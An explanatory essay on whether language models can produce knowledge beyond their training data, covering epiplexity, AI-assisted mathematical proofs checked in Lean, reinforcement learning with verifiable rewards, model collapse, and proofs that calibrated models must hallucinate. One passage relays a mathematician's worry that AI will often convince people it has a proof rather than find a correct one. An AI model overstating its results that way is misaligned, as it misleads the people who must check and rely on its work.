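This seems to prove the closure claim, that a model can know only what its training data state or imply, but it assumes that the corpus is the model's only source. That assumption fails once developers add people's ratings, search results or laboratory measurements. More importantly here, it also measures information as if the reader had unlimited computing power.

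The number 8,633 is the product of two primes. The number determines its factors, so someone who already knows it gains zero bits of information by learning that they are 89 and 97. The same is true of a number with hundreds of digits, even if factoring it would take longer than anyone can wait. Theorems also carry no information in this sense, because whether a statement follows from the axioms is not a matter of chance. For a theorem, the inequality therefore becomes 0 ≤ 0, whether or not the model can prove it.

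This puzzle also arises in logic, where philosophers ask how anyone can learn from deduction if the conclusion of a valid argument is already contained in the premises. In 1952, Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel proposed measuring the information in a sentence by the possibilities it excludes. A logical truth excludes none, so it carries no information. They accepted this result because their measure described an ideal receiver who already knows all of logic and mathematics. Jaakko Hintikka later used the phrase "scandal of deduction" for the failure to explain what the rest of us learn from deduction. Explaining that requires a measure of information that depends on how much the reader can compute.

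### What a limited reasoner can use

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose such a measure. They start from three statements that hold in classical information theory but seem to conflict with practice.

In classical information theory, a fixed procedure cannot meaningfully increase information. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, learned from no human games. It started with the rules and a learning algorithm, both short, and played against itself until it was better than any person. Its weights are large, but by the classical measures they contain barely more information than the short instructions that produced them. Finzi and colleagues think a theory that implies AlphaZero learned almost nothing leaves out something important.

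Classical theory also implies that the order of the data doesn't affect how much information they contain. Yet language models learn English better from left to right than in reverse, and cryptography relies on functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert.

The last of the three statements, that a model trained to predict data can at best match the process that generated them, is misleading if it is taken to mean that the model cannot learn any structure that the process lacked. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either live or dead, shows why. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. The rules refer only to a cell and its neighbours, but they produce gliders, patterns of five live cells that reappear one square further along a diagonal every four steps. An observer with unlimited computing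 power can predict the grid by applying the rules repeatedly, but one with little time does better to learn how gliders behave, and so gains knowledge that is not stated in the rules.

To make this precise, Finzi and colleagues set a time limit and consider every program that can assign probabilities to a dataset *D* within it. They choose the program *P* that minimises

|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*D*)],

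where |*P*| is the length of the program in bits and the second term is the average number of bits needed to specify the data with the program's help. The length of the winning program is the epiplexity of the data, meaning the structure that an observer with that much time can learn. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that such an observer has to treat as random.

A pseudorandom generator shows how far these quantities can differ from the classical one. It stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin flips. The table applies the paper's results to strings of a million bits, assuming the generator is secure.

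| A string of a million bits | Shannon (classical) entropy | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating 0s and 1s, starting with either | 1 bit | Very small | Very small |
| Coin flips | 1,000,000 bits | About 1,000,000 bits | Very small |
| Output of a generator with a 256-bit seed | 256 bits | About 1,000,000 bits | Very small |

In the last row, computation has turned 256 random bits into what looks like a million random bits, without adding anything to learn. Other computations, such as the Game of Life, produce learnable structure in addition to apparent randomness.

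Nobody can search every program, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler method tracks a model's loss, its average error in bits per token, and adds up how much it exceeds its final value at each token of training. Suppose the loss falls steadily from 5 bits to 3 over a billion tokens and then stays there. The excess averages 1 bit per token over those billion tokens, so the model has absorbed roughly a billion bits of structure. In their experiments, some ways of ordering the same data raised the estimate and helped models on unfamiliar tasks, even though the models predicted their training data less well.

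Epiplexity measures how much structure a model can extract, but not whether that structure is useful for a given task. Its definition also assumes the best program that runs within the time limit, which training may never find. The data processing inequality still holds for Shannon's measure of information. Finzi and colleagues instead measure what a reasoner with limited computing time can use, and by that measure computation can produce something new. Whether language models produce new truths this way is an empirical question, and it is easiest to answer in mathematics, where other people and programs can check the result.

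### The unit distance problem

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs. If the points have whole-number coordinates, each one far from the edge has 12 others at a distance of exactly 5, because 25 is both 0² + 5² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid fivefold turns these distances into 1. With larger grids and better-chosen distances, the number of pairs grows like *n* to the power 1 + *c*/log log *n*, where *c* is a constant. This exponent falls slowly towards 1 as *n* increases, and Erdős conjectured that the same would happen with any arrangement.

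In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture by constructing arrangements of points whose exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) checked the proof and published a simpler version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. In that version the fixed amount is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed positive amount is enough to disprove the conjecture.

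The points of the square grid are the whole numbers of a number system that includes the square root of −1. The model used other number systems, as people had considered doing before. Its new step was to use more and more elaborate systems while keeping the size of the region fixed. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, explains that this was easy to miss because the natural generalisation of the grid to any single number system of the relevant kind gives the same bound that Erdős found, so nothing suggests that a sequence of them would do better.

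Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, writes that nobody intervened once the model had the problem. Afterwards, OpenAI's staff reworked the exposition with the company's coding tool Codex, and Sawin noticed that a construction using several prime numbers needed only one.

The mathematicians disagree somewhat about how original the model was. Its proof relies heavily on methods already in the literature, and Gowers guesses that a short series of hints, beginning with "look for a counterexample", would have taken an expert most of the way to it. Gowers himself had never thought of trying to disprove the conjecture. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks a group of suitable experts would have found a counterexample in about the time they spent studying the model's, if they had looked for one, but that they had no reason to. Arul Shankar, however, credits current models with "original ingenious ideas".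 Jacob Tsimerman, who had looked for a counterexample and failed to find one, warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished.

Who is right hardly matters for the containment claim, that a model can know only what some training document states. No document stated the result, so that claim is false even if everything needed to derive the result was in print. The result doesn't refute the closure claim, because it follows from what was in print.

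*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) provides some evidence that the result did not depend on one unusual model. After OpenAI's announcement, a team of agents built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on the problem without internet access. The system ran for 15 rounds, passing partial results and failed attempts from each round to the next, and produced a 22-page draft with the same central idea.

Successes like this can make AI seem more reliable than it is. Wood points out that the published proof leaves out all the times AI claimed to have a proof and was wrong. She expects that it will often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to find a correct one.

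### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes a few numbers and returns a few numbers, using only addition and multiplication. According to the Jacobian conjecture, if such a map can be undone in a small region around every point, another polynomial map can undo it everywhere. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three variables that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes it out in full. It turns *x*, *y* and *z* into the three numbers

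(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*),

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*),

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*.

A reader can check by hand that the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0), so this output doesn't determine the input. The remaining step is to calculate the map's Jacobian determinant, which describes how the map stretches or shrinks a small region. The determinant is −2 everywhere, and because it is never zero, the map can be undone locally. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

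The counterexample is easy to check, but Tao concludes that brute force was very unlikely to find it. For a typical map of this kind, he counts 1,299 coefficients that would have to vanish and only 120 that one can adjust. Mathematicians later worked out a geometric explanation. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic, and a typical cubic has three linear factors. Any of the three could have been the original linear polynomial, so three different inputs lead to the same product.

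People also chose the problem the model worked on. Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, suggested it, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) recounts that a couple of days later, a blogger asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before someone found a counterexample, and Claude replied that no counterexample had been found. A model could in principle derive the counterexample by reasoning, but a model trained before the announcement could not have worked out that it had happened.

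### Proofs in Lean

Two results from November 2026 are too long or too technical for most readers to check by hand. The first concerns the determinant and the permanent of a table of numbers. For a table with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, both are sums of many more products, over two billion billion for a 20-by-20 table. A shortcut computes the determinant of that table in a few thousand steps. Since the late 1970s, complexity theorists have conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, written VP ≠ VNP.

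On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of the conjecture, which *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes. A method counts as efficient if its number of steps grows like a fixed power of the table's size *n*, which can be written as exp(*c* log *n*). Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent takes at least exp(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) additions and multiplications, for some constant *c*. OpenAI's proof has an exponent of 5/4 instead of 4/3. Both bounds eventually exceed every fixed power of *n*, but they are far below the roughly 2ⁿ steps the best known method needs.

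Both proofs come with versions for the proof checker Lean. Aaronson credits AI with solving the problem but does not say how much people guided it. A paper that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted the same day is clearer about the human role. It gives the first non-random algorithm that finds the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects a network, in time proportional to the network's size. The three write that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came up with all the main ideas, and that they verified, simplified and clarified those ideas.

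The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. Treating each whole number *x* as prime with probability 1/ln *x* gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to *n*. The hypothesis is that the error in this estimate never grows much faster than √*n*. When *n* is a trillion, there are about 38 billion primes, and √*n* is only a million.

Earlier in 2026, an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but Anthropic reported that it made progress on a related problem. The hypothesis is equivalent to saying that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line, and Claude raised the share proven to be there from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. On 20 November, Alpöge released a full proof, made with Claude, as about 17 million lines of Lean code.

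The next day, the developers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had already vetted Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several separately written checkers then accepted the proof. Aaronson notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody has had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one have failed.

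A certificate covers only the formal proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on another result, OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one, so readers can't rely on the certificate to verify the written argument. Alpöge's proof avoids this problem because it has no written version.

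Alpöge contributed far more to this proof than anyone did to the disproof of Erdős's conjecture. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, emphasises that Alpöge guided the model for months, and argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge began with an easier version of the problem, then moved the search to a setting in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He says that Claude made a key suggestion near the end. Marcus's point is a reason not to credit the proof to the model alone, but it does not support the containment claim, because the proof was not in any document and Alpöge did not already know it.

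De Toffoli and Duede object in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight, and that 17 million lines of code do not. This is a reasonable view of what mathematicians want, but someone who accepts it can still agree that the hypothesis is true and that nobody knew so before.

### Tracing where a discovery came from

Conclusions about what a model can do often depend on who had the idea for a proof, even though the truth of the theorem does not. The origin of an idea can be disputed even in mathematics. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumours about where OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof had come from were already circulating when the company announced it, and that OpenAI denied all allegations.

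The question is even harder to answer in empirical science. Suppose a company's AI agents search public DNA databases and report an enzyme system as new. A group of biologists replies that it had already found the same system and discussed it with the company's model before publishing.

The match between the two findings could have several explanations. The agents may have found the system independently, by noticing the same pattern as the biologists in the same kind of data. People who already had a good idea of where to look may have pointed the agents there. Or the biologists' conversations may have ended up in the model's training data. To tell which is right, outsiders would need the prompts, the agents' records and the training data. Even then, they would have to judge how much a hint had helped, much as Gowers tried to do for the unit distance problem.

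Whichever is right, the DNA sequences were already on record, and the discovery consisted of noticing something in them. If the recorded data do not settle what the enzymes do, someone will have to run an experiment.

### Search, reasoning and rewards

One way to find something new is to try many things and keep what works. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes programs, an automatic test scores them, and the model tries to improve on the best. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that a team applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, equalled it on 36 and fell short on the other 8. One member of the team, Javier Gómez-Serrano, thinks an expert could have obtained any one of these results with a few months' work.

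But search needs good proposals, and Tao's count for the Jacobian counterexample shows that blind trial and error can be hopeless. Written reasoning helps by letting a model build on its own intermediate results. Shankar read the reasoning that led to the unit distance proof and found that the model ran quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics, mostly looking for a counterexample. When it reached the crucial idea, it slowed down and worked out the details methodically.

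Models reason like this largely because of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, and researchers disagree about whether such training adds anything to what a model could already do. Kambhampati and colleagues argued that it can only select among attempts that the base model already produces. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, it succeeds at least once in *k* attempts with probability

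1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given many attempts, sometimes hundreds. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already find, but also makes it lose some of the rarer ones.

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reached a different conclusion after training a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer and on more kinds of problems than usual. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest. On some tasks it already handled well, training added little or even narrowed what it could solve. The original model had already learned from the answers of a stronger reasoning model, so it was not strictly a base model.

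Counting correct answers can also overstate the base model's ability. Many of these tests use problems from a US competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have about a 23 percent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore also required the reasoning to be correct, as judged by another model. On this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on the competition problems however many attempts both models had.

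A language model gives every possible text some probability, so saying that a base model "could already" solve a problem means little if the number of attempts is unlimited. Suppose a proof takes ten steps and the base model gets each step right one time in ten. It will produce the whole proof, on average, once in 10 billion attempts. If training on easier problems raises its success at each step to 90 percent, it will produce the proof about 35 percent of the time. Kambhampati and colleagues are right that there is nothing to reinforce on a problem the model never solves, but the model can learn the steps from other problems.

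Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) make a related argument in *Inverse Knowledge Search over Verifiable Reasoning*. Textbooks and web pages mostly give conclusions and leave out the long derivations behind them, so a base model has almost no chance of writing such a derivation. Training that rewards correct final answers makes long derivations common in its output. They argue this rather than measure it, but it suggests how training can take a model beyond its corpus without adding new facts. However, the reward reinforces a lucky guess as much as a sound derivation.

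### Training on generated text

If models can produce new knowledge, developers can train other models on it. But repeatedly training models on generated text can destroy knowledge. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes a series of models, each trained on text written by the one before. The rarest material disappeared first, and the later models wrote increasingly repetitive and garbled text. This decline, called model collapse, resembles the loss of quality in the resaved JPEG from Chiang's analogy.

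Part of the loss would occur even with a perfect model. Suppose one document in a million mentions a certain fact, and a model that reproduces this frequency exactly writes a million new documents. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37 percent. If the next model trains only on those documents, the data processing inequality applies in full, and the model cannot recover an arbitrary fact that is missing from them. A later model may be able to recover a missing theorem, though, by proving it again.

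*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that models did not collapse when generated text was added to the original data instead of replacing it. Checking the generated text also helps, by removing errors before the next model learns them.

Li and colleagues built a large checked collection of this kind. Starting from about 200 university courses, they had models write around 3 million scientific questions and discarded roughly 5 percent for faulty premises. At least two models from different companies then answered each question, and a derivation stayed in the collection only if their final answers agreed. The check was necessary because the models were often wrong. In a sample of physics questions, their success rate was about 70 percent at undergraduate level and 50 percent at graduate level.

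Li and colleagues argue that different models are unlikely to reach the same correct answer through different mistakes. The greater danger is that they reach the same wrong answer, which is more likely if they were trained on similar text. Agreement between models is therefore a weaker check than a proof checker, which does not depend on the models' training data. A laboratory test can add more than either, because its result can supply information about the world that the training data left unsettled.

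### The limit that remains

If no document gives a stranger's birthday and nothing in the corpus makes one date more likely than another, the corpus has zero mutual information with the birthday. By the data processing inequality, so do the model's weights. More computing power can bring the model closer to an ideal reader, who sees everything that follows from the corpus, but even that reader would not know the birthday. However long the model searches or reasons, its chance of naming the right day stays at about 1 in 365 until a register, a relative or some other source supplies the missing 8.5 bits.

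The same limit applies to the history of mathematics. In a passage that Aaronson quotes, Riemann wrote in 1859 that he had put aside the search for a proof of his hypothesis after "some fleeting vain attempts". A model has now helped to prove the hypothesis, but if Riemann left no trace of those attempts, no model can work out what they were.

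## Would a model hallucinate if its training text contained no errors?

A model can't get a birthday from training text that neither states nor implies it, but that doesn't explain why it gives a wrong date instead of declining to answer. Training text contains many errors that a model can repeat, but many false answers don't look copied. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Models trained on similar text would probably give the same wrong answer if they were copying it from that text.

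Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a base model that predicts text well would hallucinate about arbitrary facts even if its training text contained no errors. How often it did so would depend on how many facts the text stated only once.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala imagine a source that produces only true documents, each containing at most one fact. A typical fact is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. The training corpus consists of *n* documents drawn at random from this source. The missing mass is the probability that the next document drawn will contain a fact that isn't in the corpus.

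Nobody can observe the missing mass directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate it, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate is the number of facts that appear exactly once, called singletons, divided by *n*, the number of documents. If we take a random document out of the corpus, its fact is absent from the others only if it is a singleton. The share of singletons is therefore how often a document contains a fact that the others don't, and the next document should contain a new fact about equally often. Suppose that ten documents give birthdays: five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and two each give the birthday of a person mentioned nowhere else. The estimated missing mass is 2/10, or 20 percent. With realistic amounts of data the estimate is very accurate, since its error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*.

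If 20 percent of future documents will state one of these new facts, a good predictor should give about 20 percent of its probability to statements outside its corpus. But the corpus doesn't show which of those statements are true, so the model spreads that probability over all the plausible ones, and nearly all of them are false. When the model writes text using the same probabilities, about 20 percent of its statements will be false.

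Hallucination comes from using the same probabilities both to predict text and to generate it. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful, but a program that writes a whole sentence about what Alexa Wilkins had for lunch is almost certainly making it up. Kalai and Vempala suggest that if half of all such posts about lunch appear only once, about half of those a calibrated model writes will be made up.

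### From writing to judging

Kalai and colleagues later derived this result from a more general one, which compares writing a statement with judging whether a statement is valid. Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible errors. Each statement has probability *p* under the source and *q* under the model, and *p* is zero for every error. The model's error rate, err, is the sum of *q* over all statements in *E*.

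Now imagine a test. Half the time, the examiner shows a valid statement drawn from the source, and half the time an error picked at random from *E*. A language model can take this test without further training. It accepts a statement if it would write it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors, and otherwise rejects it. If *m* is the share of the test it gets wrong, then

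err ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ,

where δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the total that the source gives them.

The proof is short. Each error in *E* makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, so accepting one adds that much to *m*. But the model accepts an error only if it would write that error with a probability above 1/|*E*|, so each accepted error adds more than twice as much to err.

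The model can also misclassify valid statements by rejecting them. Let *R* be the set of everything it rejects. The valid statements in *R* add *p*(*R*)/2 to *m*. The model gives *R* a total probability of at least *p*(*R*) − δ. Valid statements account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of this, because there are at most |*V*| of them, each with a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest goes to errors. Adding the two contributions gives the bound.

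This argument doesn't depend on transformers or on writing one token at a time. The term |*V*|/|*E*| is small whenever falsehoods greatly outnumber truths, as they do for birthdays, so a model can realistically avoid errors only if δ is large.

Suppose, for example, that the source mentions 1,000 people's birthdays equally often, and the corpus includes 800 of them. There are 365,000 possible statements, of which 1,000 are true. One model matches the source by giving 80 percent of its probability to the 800 birthdays it has seen and spreading the rest evenly over all the dates for the other 200 people. A more cautious model gives 99 percent to the birthdays it has seen.

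| | Model that matches the source | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the test it gets wrong (*m*) | 10% | 10% |
| δ | 0 | 19% |
| Lowest error rate the bound allows | 19.7% | 0.7% |
| Actual error rate | 19.9% | 1.0% |
| Average of −log *q* in pretraining | 8.09 | 8.52 |

Both models have learned the same 800 birthdays and perform equally well as judges. The cautious model makes far fewer errors, but it does worse on the quantity that pretraining minimises, because it gives too little probability to the true birthdays that were not in its training data.

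### Why pretraining favours calibration

The quantity δ roughly measures calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which she forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if statements to which it gives similar probabilities appear, on average, about as often in its output as in the source. Calibration does not require much knowledge, since a forecaster who gives the annual average chance of rain every day is also calibrated.

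Kalai and colleagues show why pretraining tends to make δ small. They multiply the probability of every statement the model accepts by a number *s*, then rescale all probabilities to add up to 1. At *s* = 1, the slope of the pretraining loss equals the probability the model gives to the accepted statements minus the probability the source gives them, and δ is the size of that slope. If δ is not zero, the model can reduce its loss by shifting probability toward or away from the accepted statements, and gradient descent will usually find such a simple improvement. In the example, the cautious model would shift probability away from the birthdays it has seen until their share fell from 99 to 80 percent.

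Experiments suggest that real base models are well calibrated, but they measure calibration only on question answering. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports more than 650 evaluations of base and post-trained models. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated about the meaning of their answers, including models with under a billion parameters. When base models wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems, they were poorly calibrated and usually underconfident. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also reports that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that post-training makes them less so.

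Good calibration leads to false statements because it concerns how often a model writes a statement, and a model that writes a date with a probability of 1 in 365 still presents it as a fact when it picks it. The low probability of every date also shows that the model lacks the answer. A developer could in principle use that information to make the model decline, but pretraining doesn't train it to do so.

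### If 20 percent of birthdays appear once

To get from judging back to singletons, Kalai and colleagues consider questions that each have one correct answer, with every possible answer equally likely beforehand. They also allow the source to reply "I don't know" to some questions. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the corpus answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, *N*. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

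err ≥ sr − 2/*w* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where *w* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

For birthdays, *w* is 364, so the second term is about half a percentage point. With a billion training examples, the third is also about half a point. If 20 percent of the birthday statements in the corpus are singletons, a calibrated base model must give a false birthday at least 19 percent of the time. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is almost exactly this minimum, so no proof could raise the minimum much.

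The main step in the proof is to imagine that the birthdays missing from the corpus are drawn at random after training, which we can do because the model doesn't depend on them. Suppose that, when judging whether dates are correct, the model accepts a fraction *f* of the possible dates for one of these people. It then wrongly rejects the true date with probability 1 − *f* and wrongly accepts a random false one with probability *f*. True and false dates appear equally often in the test, so the model is wrong half the time on these people, whatever *f* is. The bound doubles the error rate, so they contribute the whole missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

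The 20 percent refers to statements in the corpus, not to people, and the theorem assumes that users ask about people as often as the corpus mentions them. Users who mostly ask about obscure people should get more false answers. Every large corpus states country capitals many times, so their singleton rate is close to zero, and Kalai and colleagues note that models rarely get them wrong.

Adding more admissions of ignorance to the corpus would not stop a base model from hallucinating. The model learns how often writers reply "I don't know" to a question, but their replies reflect gaps in their own knowledge, which differ from the model's. The model constructed by Kalai and colleagues declines to answer at exactly the same rate as the source, and otherwise guesses when asked for a birthday it has not seen.

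### Other causes of error

The bound also covers errors unrelated to rare facts, because anything that makes valid statements hard to recognise increases *m*. For example, the model may be unable to represent the pattern. A trigram model predicts each word from only the two before it, so it cannot use an earlier "she" or "he" to predict whether "completely out of" continues with "her mind" or "his mind". If both pronouns are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

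Kalai and colleagues give a similar explanation for letter counting. DeepSeek-V3, which miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one D. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, DeepSeek-V3's error was not caused by information missing from that data.

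Some questions have an answer that no efficient program can find. An encrypted message has one correct decryption, but if the encryption is secure, nobody without the key can do much better than guess. Suppose a base model trains on text that contains only correct answers to such questions. If the model is calibrated and cannot break the encryption, it will almost always answer new ones wrongly, and more text of the same kind would not help.

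Unfamiliar prompts can also cause errors. Kalai and colleagues give the example of the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. This question may be rare in the training text while similar-looking questions with a different answer are common. Kalai and Vempala add prompts that have no true continuation, such as "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". A base model is trained to predict how a text continues, and text that begins this way is rarely followed by a statement that the elves don't exist.

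Real training text does contain errors, and models copy them. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which models repeated common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical falsehoods from their training data. If 5 percent of the training statements about a topic repeat a myth, about 5 percent of a calibrated base model's statements about that topic should too. Kalai and colleagues expect such errors to push the error rate above the minimum for error-free training text.

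Errors copied from training text are probably more consistent than invented ones. A model that has to guess a birthday gives a new date each time, but if thousands of pages repeat the same myth, the model may repeat it consistently and with high probability. In that case, asking the same question several times would not expose the mistake. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) does not count copied errors, such as "The Earth is flat", as hallucinations.

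### Testing the prediction

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the singleton prediction on models whose training data they fully controlled. They took statements from a film database, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and trained bigram models on them. These models choose each item using only the one before it, so they can easily combine parts of two true statements into a false one, for example by giving a film the right director but the year of a different film.

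Miao and Kearns varied the share of singletons from 0 to 100 percent by changing how often statements repeated. The hallucination rate rose in a roughly straight line from about 0 to about 50 percent. The theory predicts an increase, but this one was only half as fast as suggested by the simple rule that the hallucination rate is at least the share of singletons. That rule holds only for well-calibrated models, and these models became less calibrated as singletons increased. Poorer calibration lowers the minimum rate, so the results are compatible with the bound. A model's hallucination rate therefore can't be read directly from its corpus.

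If calibration forces a model to make errors, deliberately spoiling its calibration should reduce them. Miao and Kearns tried this by fine-tuning four small transformers on invented biographies and repeating some of the examples. In one test, about 28 percent of the training examples were singletons. Repeating 5 percent of the examples ten times near the end of training cut T5-small's hallucinations by about 40 percent. Its accuracy when asked directly for a person's details stayed about the same, so it had not learned more facts, but it wrote more often about the ones it had learned best.

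The remedy worked less well in two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots. Repeating examples early in training reduced hallucinations by only 8 to 10 percent, and repeating them late increased hallucinations. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often, and that heavy repetition could make it worse at learning general rules such as arithmetic.

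### Saying something new

These results leave open whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that in Kalai and Vempala's framework the model would also have to stop saying anything new. In their terms, a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. When the data are all true, every hallucinating model innovates, because its false statements cannot have come from the data. They also prove that the reverse, that an innovating model hallucinates, is almost always true.

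Suppose the training text doesn't include the birthdays of 200 people. With 365 possible dates for each person, there are 73,000 possible statements, of which 200 are true. If all of them look equally likely, any one the model writes has a 364/365 chance of being false. In this example, a bound from Das and Srivastava implies that, with 95 percent probability, at least 94.5 percent of the probability the model assigns to these statements falls on false ones.

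When a person's birthday is missing from the training text, the model can't improve its odds of stating it correctly by distributing probability differently across the possible dates. Spreading the probability widely puts most of it on false statements, since most of the dates are wrong, and the model has no basis for concentrating it on a few. A larger corpus helps only by stating more of the missing birthdays, and the same odds apply to those still missing.

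In a small experiment, Das and Srivastava also trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and measured how often the models wrote something that was not in the training data. They then judged whether each new text could be a review, and asked four language models to do the same. Models that wrote new text more often also failed this test more often. But the test measures whether a text makes sense as a review, not whether it is true, and simple word-sequence models often write nonsense. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about factual errors in modern language models.

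### Breadth against validity

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) studies the same tension without assuming anything about probabilities. It describes a game in which an opponent secretly chooses an infinite set of valid strings from a list of candidate sets, then reveals the strings one at a time. A program must reach a point after which every string it produces is new and valid, but it gets no feedback on its earlier attempts.

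Suppose the strings are replaced by integers, and the valid set is either all the integers or all those from some minimum upwards. The opponent has so far revealed every integer from −5 to 100. The program can safely output 101, which is valid in either case, but −6 is risky because −5 might be the minimum. If the opponent later reveals −6, the same doubt arises about −7. A program that outputs only larger and larger integers will never make a mistake, but it will leave out infinitely many valid ones if the valid set is all the integers.

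Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a program can always win this game, for any list of candidates that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. It wins by restricting itself to an ever narrower range of strings. This was surprising because Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown decades earlier that for most interesting lists, no program can work out from examples alone which set is the valid one. So a program can learn to produce valid strings even when it can't work out which set they come from.

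Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether the loss of breadth was necessary, and *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) also takes up this question. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that it is necessary for most lists. For those lists, no model that writes one token at a time can eventually produce all the unseen valid strings and no invalid ones. If one could, we could identify the valid set by checking whether the model can write −6, −7 and so on, but Gold and Angluin's results rule out identifying it. The proof also covers a language model connected to other software, such as a program that runs code.

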